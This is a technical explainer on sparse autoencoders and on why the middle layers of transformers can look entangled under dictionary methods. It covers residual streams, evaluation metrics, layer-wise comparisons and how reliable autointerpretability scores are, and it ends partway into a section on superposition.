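# Why middle layers of transformers can look entangled under sparse dictionary methods, and what that means for token-level analysis

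## What a middle layer holds and how a sparse dictionary reads it

Sparse dictionary methods describe what goes on inside a language model by rewriting the long list of numbers it computes at some point in a text as a short sum of learned directions. The hope is that each direction has a meaning a person can put into words. The most common of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). At a model's middle layers, roughly the central third to half of its depth, the results can look entangled. Analysts use "entangled" to mean at least four different things, and whether the results really are entangled, and why, depends on which meaning is intended.

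### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses vectors of 2,304 numbers. After the last layer, a transformer converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

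Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It takes content from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a mixture of it to the current vector. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and maps the result back to the original size.

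Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the update is

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

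Applying the rule over and over, back to the first layer, gives

$$h_{\ell} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the model started from. After 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, then, the vector at one position is a sum of 27 terms: the starting vector, 13 attention outputs and 13 MLP outputs. A dictionary trained on the residual stream receives only the total. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For any fixed input it does little more than reweight the terms, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.)

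### Neurons, features and latents

The obvious way to read such a model is one neuron at a time, and sometimes this works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia family of open models, where single neurons in the middle layers detect contexts such as French text or program code. Switching off one French neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. So even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on the model's predictions.

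Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

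The neuron-by-neuron approach does not work in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect the 700th number in the vector to mean anything on its own. Any meaning has to lie in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

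A *feature* is a property that the model itself is thought to represent, such as "this text is Python code". Under the fairly strict definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the feature's activity must predict the property and also have a causal effect on related behaviour. A *latent* is one learned unit of a dictionary, which may or may not match a feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" to keep this distinction. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a finding about the dictionary for a finding about the model.

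### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE is a small separate network. Researchers run the language model over a lot of text, record the activations at one place (such as the residual stream after layer 13), and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active latents.

Call one recorded vector $x$, with $n$ numbers in it. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies an activation function $\sigma$:

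$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

The result is a list of $M$ strengths, one per latent, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Most of them should be zero, largely because of the activation function. ReLU turns every negative score into zero. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes scores below it, and leaves scores above it unchanged.

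The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each latent $i$ owns a direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. In its general form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

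a squared error plus a penalty $S$ for using too many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ReLU and took the sum of the strengths as the penalty. That has a side effect, since training can lower the penalty just by shrinking every strength, at the price of reconstructions that come out too small. The JumpReLU dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active latents instead. TopK needs no such penalty because $K$ already fixes the number.

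No term in this loss measures whether a latent means anything. Nor does any term look at the model's predictions or at neighbouring tokens. A toy case with invented numbers shows what can follow from that. Let the activation have two numbers, $x = (3, 4.2)$, and let the dictionary have three latents: one for French text with direction $(1, 0)$, one for legal text with direction $(0, 1)$, and one for French legal text with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same directions, with all offsets at zero. The three scores are then 3, 4.2 and

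$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4.2 = 5.16.$$

A TopK encoder with $K = 1$ keeps only the last. The reconstruction is $5.16 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128)$, and the squared error is $0.096^2 + 0.072^2 = 0.0144$.

The French and legal latents together would have rebuilt $x$ perfectly, with strengths 3 and 4.2. But with a penalty of 0.1 per active latent, using both gives a loss of 0.2, while the slightly inaccurate reconstruction from the "French legal text" latent gives 0.1144, so training favours the single latent. An analyst looking at this token would find "French legal text" and no sign of the plain French latent. The model may represent French legal text as a property of its own or as two separate properties, but the loss is the same in both cases.

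Real dictionaries are far bigger. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses dictionaries for Gemma that have about 16,000 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Between 59 and 141 of those latents are active on an average token, depending on the layer. The largest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have a million latents. Methods closely related to the SAE include transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024), and crosscoders, which cover several layers at once.

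What latents respond to changes with depth. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire on one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, 91% of those they found were in layer 0. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares latents with the model's input and output token vectors. The match with input tokens is high in early layers and falls with depth, while the match with output tokens starts near zero and rises. A middle-layer latent is therefore often less closely tied to the current word than an early-layer latent is, but not yet strongly tied to the next word. This makes it harder for a person to name, even without entanglement.

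### How researchers score a dictionary

Four numbers recur in this literature.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so it measures how short the descriptions are. In the toy case it is 1.

Variance unexplained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many tokens. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction; a dictionary that scores 1 does no better than returning $\bar{x}$ every time.

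Loss increase measures the damage to the model's predictions. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises, where that loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss increase can differ from variance unexplained because a direction can have high variance but little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which 593 latents of an ordinary SAE clustered around one high-variance direction. Disturbing that direction barely changed the model's output anywhere after the first token. A dictionary that Braun and colleagues trained using the model's output had only two latents for the same direction.

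The autointerpretability score is an attempt to measure meaning. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. For the first five latents in one of their layer 1 dictionaries, scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. McDougall and colleagues instead have the model sort passages by whether the latent fires, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. They also say that the field has no consensus on how to measure dictionary quality reliably.

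### Four meanings of "entangled"

When someone calls a middle layer entangled under an SAE, the complaint may be any of these:

- (a) *Mixed latents*: one latent fires on pieces of text that seem unrelated.
- (b) *Incomplete reconstruction*: much of the activation remains unexplained, whether one counts variance or loss increase.
- (c) *Unstable latents*: training the dictionary again, with nothing changed but the random starting values, gives different latents.
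- (d) *Cross-token content*: the vector at one position carries information about other tokens.

Only (d) is a fact about the model alone, and it would hold even if nobody had ever trained a dictionary, because it is what attention is for. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believe the vector at a position often has room reserved for information about other tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes the related point that SAEs treat each token's activation as independent of the last, even though neighbouring activations share many attributes. The other three senses describe a particular dictionary fitted to a particular model, and a different dictionary might do better.

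A dictionary can improve in one of these four senses without improving in another. In the middle of the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that allowing more active latents or using a wider dictionary improved reconstruction, which is sense (b), but had no significant effect on autointerpretability scores, the usual proxy for sense (a).

It is also only a proxy. The best-scoring of those five latents from Cunningham and colleagues, at 0.57, was described as firing on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. That looks like a mixed latent. A description that lists two unrelated things can still predict firing well, so a respectable score does not rule out (a).

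Senses (b) and (c) also don't always hold together. Shi and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output and got the loss increase below 45% of the baseline at the same L0. Yet the dictionaries trained on the output alone contained different latents from one random start to the next. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". This combination is probably the most awkward for an analyst, because the dictionary passes the behavioural test but the names it supplies may still be specific to one training run.

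### Reading a single token

Token-level analysis means drawing conclusions about one token position from the latents active there. An analyst picks a word in a text, lists which latents fire on it and how strongly, looks up what each seems to respond to, and infers what the model was representing or doing at that point. Bricken and colleagues published a token-level view of 25 texts that shows every latent active on each token.

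Sparse dictionaries are attractive because they deal with particular cases. Bricken and colleagues list what a good decomposition would let researchers do. Several items concern a single example, such as working out how much one feature contributed to a layer's output or showing that the network used a given property of the text to produce its answer. Others apply more broadly, such as watching for a worrying feature while the model runs. Averages over a whole dictionary do not show whether it can do any of these things.

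Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the prediction that fell most was "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. An analyst who finds this latent active at the apostrophe in "let's" therefore has a description of when it fires and some evidence of what it does. The latent is not mixed in sense (a), but it does involve (d). It doesn't fire on some apostrophes, and the same dictionary has separate latents for those in "they'll" and in "don't", so which one fires depends on the surrounding text as well as the apostrophe.

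An apostrophe is about as easy a case as token-level analysis gets. Cho and colleagues tested many such easy cases by deleting single-word latents at 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a set of dictionaries. At 178 of those layers, the deletion significantly lowered the logit of the matching word. The eventual effect depended on who had trained the dictionary. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98% of the time, but the model compensated much less well for the loss of latents from two other families. A small effect from deleting a latent may therefore reflect how the dictionary was trained more than how the model works.

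## What measurements layer by layer show, and how far the scores can be trusted

When someone trains the same kind of sparse dictionary at several depths of one model, the scores mostly don't dip in the middle layers, as they should if those layers were a special problem for the method. Of the six comparisons below, three have their weakest scores late in the model, and two have their best scores in the middle.

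### Comparisons of meaning

In an early comparison from 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tested dictionary latents against other directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, whose six layers are numbered 0 to 5. They gave each dictionary 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the stream, and scored 150 of them per layer for autointerpretability. They also scored single coordinates of the stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (those along which activations vary most) and independent component analysis, or ICA (those whose values are as statistically independent as possible). Of these alternatives, ICA scored highest.

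The SAE's lead shrank with depth. At layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and at layer 5, the last layer, it offered almost no improvement. The middle layers, 2 and 3, fall partway through this decline.

Cunningham and colleagues offered several possible reasons, only the first of which would be a fault in the dictionary. SAEs may work less well in later layers. Later features may also be more complex, since they build on earlier ones. Finally, late features are often best described by their effect on the output, but the researchers gave no information about this effect to the language model that wrote the descriptions.

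In a later benchmark, *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), the peak is in the middle layers. Its score is designed to work without a language model as judge. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of short stories about each of 1,000 well-known subjects. One story in each pair describes the subject in an extreme form, and the other describes its opposite. For "computer", the first is about a machine of unlimited power and the second is about a device that cannot add two numbers.

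For each story, they average every latent's strength over all the tokens, which gives two lists, $V_1$ and $V_2$. After some rescaling, they compute

$$\text{contrast} = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad \text{independence} = \max |V_1 + V_2 - I_{\mathrm{avg}}|,$$

where $I_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all 5,000 pairs. The final score is the sum of the two, minus a quarter of a sparsity term. They applied it to dictionaries with about 16,000 latents at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Layers 10 and 15 scored highest.

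This is evidence against a dip in the middle layers, but only weak evidence that their latents are clean. Each half of the score uses only the largest value in a list, so a dictionary can score high because one latent separates the two stories well, even if most of its other latents are mixed. Averaging over a whole story also discards the per-token activations that a token-level analyst needs.

Gulko and colleagues checked their score against SAEBench, an established set of dictionary tests. Their score and SAEBench ranked 77% of dictionary pairs in the same order. However, the dictionaries in the depth comparison had no SAEBench scores, so this check does not cover the peak at layers 10 and 15.

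In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured mixing more directly but did not compare depths. They took sets of text classes, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class. They then computed the share of all listed units that appeared on every list. For the four parts of speech, the share was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B and about 18% in a dictionary with 16,000 latents. A dictionary with 65,000 latents had even less overlap.

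So the dictionary roughly halved the overlap, to 18%. It is hard to tell how much of that is mixing in sense (a), because a latent with a single meaning, such as cooking vocabulary, could fire on "knife", "chop" and "raw" and so appear on three of the four lists.

Their finer measure compares whole distributions of activation. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of one unit's activation on class $i$, $M$ the average of these distributions over $k$ classes, and $H$ the entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). The unit's separability is

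$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score is 0 if a unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if its activations on different classes never overlap. On a set of news articles in four categories, the model's own units averaged 0.366. The 16,000-latent dictionaries averaged 0.650 at an L0 of 116 and 0.567 at an L0 of 285, so the sparser setting separated the classes better.

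Some of the dictionary's advantage probably comes from how $D$ is defined. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one class, and a latent that fires only a few times can meet that condition by chance. The only layer they name is the model's final block, where they tested the effect of suppressing latents. Their results are good evidence that dictionaries reduce mixing without removing it, but they don't show whether mixing is worse in the middle layers than elsewhere.

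### Comparisons of reconstruction

Incomplete reconstruction, sense (b), is easier to measure at every layer. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* presents training results for Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for the 12-layer GPT-2 small. At a fixed dictionary size, reconstruction gets worse in later layers and then improves before the end. L0 also rises over the layers, so the later dictionaries reconstruct less accurately even though they use more latents per token. One suggestion there is to train larger dictionaries on later layers, which may hold more features.

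*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*, has the widest coverage, with dictionaries trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. It plots loss increase against L0 at seven depths of the smaller model and nine of the larger, and describes performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout. A gentle slope or a shallow dip would fit that description, but a sudden failure in the middle layers would not.

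Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard size before training, which makes these layers easier to compare. The size of raw activations can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude. The training loss adds a squared error to a sparsity penalty, so the same penalty has much less effect at a layer with large activations, where the squared errors are also large. Without rescaling, part of any difference between layers may come from the balance between the two terms of the loss.

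*SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* provides a dictionary for each layer of a small 30-layer model, all trained with the same settings. Each dictionary has 18,432 latents, of which TopK keeps at most 50 per token. Reconstruction is best at layer 11, where the dictionary explains 98.9% of the variance, and worst at layer 29, the last layer, where it explains 87.3%. The average over all layers is 94.9%.

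The best evidence for a problem in the middle layers is in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log on the Pythia models. It estimates how many latents a TopK dictionary must keep active so that swapping in its reconstruction raises the model's loss by no more than 10%. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the estimate was about 107 latents at layer 4 and 188 at layer 12. In Pythia-70M, it was 62 at layer 1 and about 117 at layer 3. By this measure, middle layers need nearly twice as many latents as early ones. But the log has no matching estimates for late layers, so it does not show that middle layers are the worst. The dictionaries also had little training, which affects how far these estimates can be trusted.

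| Study | Model and layers | Measure | Result by depth | Weakest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layers 0 to 5 of 6 | Autointerpretability, relative to other methods | Lead shrinks; level with ICA at layer 4 | Last layer |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, six of 26 layers | Contrast between paired stories | Highest at layers 10 and 15 | Outside the middle |
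| *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Reconstruction | Worsens, then improves before the end | Late, before the end |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers) | Loss increase at a given L0 | Consistent, varying smoothly | None singled out |
| *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* | SmolLM2-135M, all 30 layers | Variance explained | 98.9% at layer 11, 87.3% at layer 29 | Last layer |
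| *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* | Pythia-410M, layers 4 and 12 of 24 | Latents needed to keep loss increase under 10% | 107 at layer 4, 188 at layer 12 | Layer 12, with no late layer to compare |

When a study covers the whole depth of a model and finds a clear weak point, that point is late, so a dip in the middle is not a general pattern. Some evidence suggests that middle layers are harder than early ones, so an analyst who finds the dictionary worse at layer 12 than at layer 2 may well be right. But the analyst is more likely seeing a decline that starts early and continues past the middle than a dip specific to the middle. All of this evidence comes from small models, and the largest in the table has 9 billion parameters.

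### Why a good reconstruction can still damage the model

The peak at SmolLM2's layer 11 is somewhat suspect, because explained variance can be high at middle depth for reasons that have little to do with the dictionary's quality. In the *Your SAE looks solved* experiments, a dictionary with 8 active latents at layer 12 of Pythia-410M explained 96.1% of the variance, yet the loss rose by 76.5%. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a dictionary with the same number of active latents explained only 80.7% of the variance, but the loss rose by 66%.

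Part of the answer is in the denominator of variance unexplained, the total variance of the activations. Per token, the two models gave

$$\frac{43.7}{226.7} = 0.193 \;\;\text{(Pythia-70M)}, \qquad \frac{161.3}{4131.1} = 0.039 \;\;\text{(Pythia-410M)}.$$

The larger model's dictionary had almost four times the squared error, over vectors twice as long, but scored better because the total variance was 18 times as large.

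Most of that variance lies along a single direction. The log measures this with the participation ratio. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1,024 if the variance is spread evenly over 1,024 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. At layer 12 of Pythia-410M it was 1.18, so close to 1 that the largest direction holds roughly $1/\sqrt{1.18}$, or 92%, of the variance. A dictionary that reconstructed only this direction would therefore score about 92%. By this estimate, the dictionary's score of 96.1% means that it captured only about half of the remaining 8%.

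At layer 4 of the same model, the participation ratio was 112, so a score of 96% would be much harder to reach there. Explained variance is therefore a poor way to compare layers. SmolLM2's peak at layer 11 could have the same cause.

The other part is the one behind Braun and colleagues' 593 clustered latents: a direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Write $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ for the error in a reconstruction. For small errors, the change in the model's loss $L$ is approximately

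$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction. An error along a direction with little variance can do great damage if $g$ is large there. Since SAE training never sees $g$, a dictionary with only 8 latents to spend does best by spending them on high-variance directions, including any that the later layers hardly use.

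Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries consistently increased the model's loss more than dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention or MLP layers, although both left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. They conjecture that this happens because the residual stream is a bottleneck. Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through it, whereas one MLP's output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output is a small error in the stream.

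Cunningham and colleagues also found substantial damage at middle depth. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) = 0.47$.

The mechanism is well supported, but the 76.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of its size. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 95%, and each dictionary in the main experiment was trained on only 10 million tokens. Training on 50 million tokens cut the loss increase for the 8-latent dictionary on Pythia-70M from 66% to 33%. Training on 100 million cut it from 28.6% to 8.0% for a 32-latent dictionary at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, and the larger model then did better than the smaller one. The log doesn't include a longer run for the 8-latent dictionary on Pythia-410M. Much of what looks like entanglement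 at these layers may therefore be the result of undertraining.

Loss increase can also mislead, because some researchers report it relative to the increase caused by deleting the activation. In an invented example, a model's loss is 3, deleting the residual stream raises it to 12, and substituting the reconstruction raises it to 3.9. The dictionary has then "recovered" 90% of the loss, even though its reconstruction raises the loss by 30%. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* warns that this metric overstates quality for the residual stream, where deletion is a much less sensible baseline than it is for an MLP.

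Replacing activations with their reconstructions can even lower the model's loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they replaced the activation with its reconstruction at whichever layer mattered most for the prediction. With 64 active latents, this lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK dictionary at layer 11 of 16 raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues argue that the reconstruction removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. But they use the actual next token to choose the layer, so the choice may carry information about that token. A reconstruction that improves the model's predictions has also changed what the model does, which is a drawback in a tool meant to describe the model.

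### How scoring can make a latent look mixed

Autointerpretability scores have their own problems, and several of them are likely to grow with depth. The procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the latent's strength on every token, and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments where the latent fires most strongly, show five of them to GPT-4 with the strengths marked, and ask for a description.
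3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the strengths on five other strongly firing fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. This is the score.
5. Skip any latent whose strength varies in fewer than 20 of the fragments.

The description thus rests on five passages from the very top of the activation range. If a latent fires strongly on one kind of text and weakly on several others, the description will cover only the first kind. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from the raw coordinates of the residual stream. Apostrophes account for a large share of the strongest activations of the coordinate that best represents them, but very little of its moderate and weak activations, so anyone who saw only the top examples would call it an apostrophe detector.

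Weak activations can also make a latent look more mixed than it is. The apostrophe latent from the same work fires weakly on other punctuation marks. A strict reader could count this as a second meaning, or as evidence that the latent represents something slightly broader than apostrophes. Activation strengths alone do not show which reading is right, and the rescaling in step 1 shrinks the weakest activations towards zero.

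Scoring only on random passages should include the weak activations again. When Cunningham and colleagues tried this, scores fell significantly, although SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. They warn that this method probably makes the scores too low. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, so a latent that rarely fires strongly may not do so at all in the sample, which leaves little for the description to predict.

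The bias towards the current token matters most for middle layers. Language models that write descriptions base them on what the marked words have in common, and they sometimes do poorly when the pattern lies in the word before or after. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that fires on tokens inside parentheses. These tokens can belong to dates, acronyms or ordinary phrases, so the latent looks badly mixed when judged by the words it fires on. But it has one clear effect, since the outputs it promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis.

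Middle-layer latents are less closely tied to the current word than early ones, so more of them should run into this problem. If the score drops from layer 2 to layer 12, the latents may have become more mixed, the features may have become harder to describe, or the procedure may be examining the wrong word. The score alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but checking how a latent affects the output can at least reveal the third.

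### Scores for models that never learned anything

High scores have a weakness too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on three random versions of each of several Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the first version, they replaced every trained weight with random numbers of matching average size and spread. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors at the input and output. The third was the model before training.

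They also built a control in which the model kept its trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the word "cat" started from a different vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored the latents with a method called fuzzing. A language model reads a latent's description and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores followed broadly the same pattern.

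The gap in scores between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Even a random network can contain describable latents, because it produces similar activations each time the same word appears. A dictionary can find a latent for the activations for "cat", and a language model can easily describe that latent as "the word cat". When the control removes this consistency, the scores collapse. A good autointerpretability score therefore shows that a latent follows some regularity in the text, but that regularity may have been there before the model learned anything.

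One measure did differ between the trained and random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token across its strongest examples, then computed the entropy of those totals after scaling them to sum to 1. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

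Entropy does not directly measure abstraction, as Heap and colleagues point out, because a latent that fires on a random assortment of words would also have high entropy. Still, the result makes a decline in the scores harder to interpret. Latents that respond to more than one particular word are a mark of a trained model, but they are also harder to describe. A middle layer could score worse than an early layer because it contains more of what the model has learned.

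### How much a score depends on the procedure

A latent's score can change a great deal when the measurement is repeated, even with the same model and dictionary. This is the main finding of van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied dictionaries at layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M and layer 16 of the 32-layer Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active latents per experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

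To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one latent's score across repeats. A value of 1 means that repeats agree perfectly. Near 0, a latent's score on one run carries almost no information about its score on the next. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor.

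One of the four scoring methods they tested was simulation, the type Cunningham and colleagues used. When only the draw of passages changed, simulation had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of −0.02 on Pythia-160M and −0.05 on Apertus-8B (estimates can fall slightly below zero). When only the wording of the description changed, the ICC was 0.86 and 0.93. So the method responds to what a description means, but the score it gives any one latent depends almost entirely on which passages are drawn.

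Detection, in which a model picks out whole passages where the latent fires, was the most stable method overall. Its ICC was 0.75 and 0.85 across description writers, but only 0.18 and 0.07 across draws. Purity, which tests whether a latent's strongest activations belong only to the concept described, was as unreliable across draws as simulation. Fuzzing's ICC never exceeded 0.35 under any of the four changes.

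That last result matters for Heap and colleagues' work, which relied mainly on fuzzing. It weakens their findings less than it might, because they compared averages over 100 latents at each layer and found similar curves with detection. Averages are much more stable than individual scores. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, while the mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705.

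The type of dictionary mattered much less than the procedure. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the choice among three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%. A latent for program code should score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles, so some sensitivity to the text is reasonable. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less plausible explanation.

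Averages from a single procedure, applied the same way at every layer, can therefore provide some evidence of how layers differ. Comparing one paper's middle-layer score with another paper's early-layer score is much riskier, because a change of text collection can produce a gap of 0.1. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer in each model, so it remains unclear whether scores are less reliable in the middle layers than elsewhere.

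Scores for single latents are less reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring latents on two different draws of passages, the two lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. An analyst who finds a low score for a middle-layer latent should therefore score it again on fresh passages before concluding that it is mixed. A high score needs the same check before anyone relies on the description.

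## Superposition as an explanation

Superposition is the usual explanation for tangled activations. When feature directions overlap, a reading along one of them picks up traces of the others. This can explain why a neuron looks mixed, but it explains a mixed latent less completely. Sparse dictionaries are meant to undo superposition, so the dictionary must also have failed to separate some features. The basic idea also doesn't explain why this would happen in the middle layers in particular.

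### Activations as sums of directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in small artificial networks, where the researchers choose the features themselves. Suppose there are $d$ features, and each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ in a space of $m$ dimensions. The activation is then

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i .$$

The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If every direction has length 1, the result is

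$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. Interference disappears when all the directions are at right angles, but an $m$-dimensional space can contain only $m$ such directions. If $d$ is larger than $m$, some directions must overlap.

Shi and colleagues' second condition for superposition is that some single decoder can recover every feature's value to a chosen accuracy. If no decoder can, the model has lost the information, and no dictionary can recover it.

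How well full-sized models follow the formula is uncertain. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to change a model's behaviour. Hewitt found two vectors that each steered well for their own task but steered for an unrelated task when added together. A single vector applied at four different lengths steered for four different tasks. Both results are hard to reconcile with the formula, in which adding two directions adds two properties and lengthening a direction only strengthens its property. But Hewitt trained the vectors to produce these effects, and they may lie far from any activation that ordinary text produces. The results are therefore good evidence that later layers can respond to directions in very nonlinear ways, but weaker evidence that normal activations aren't sums of features.

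### Three features in two dimensions

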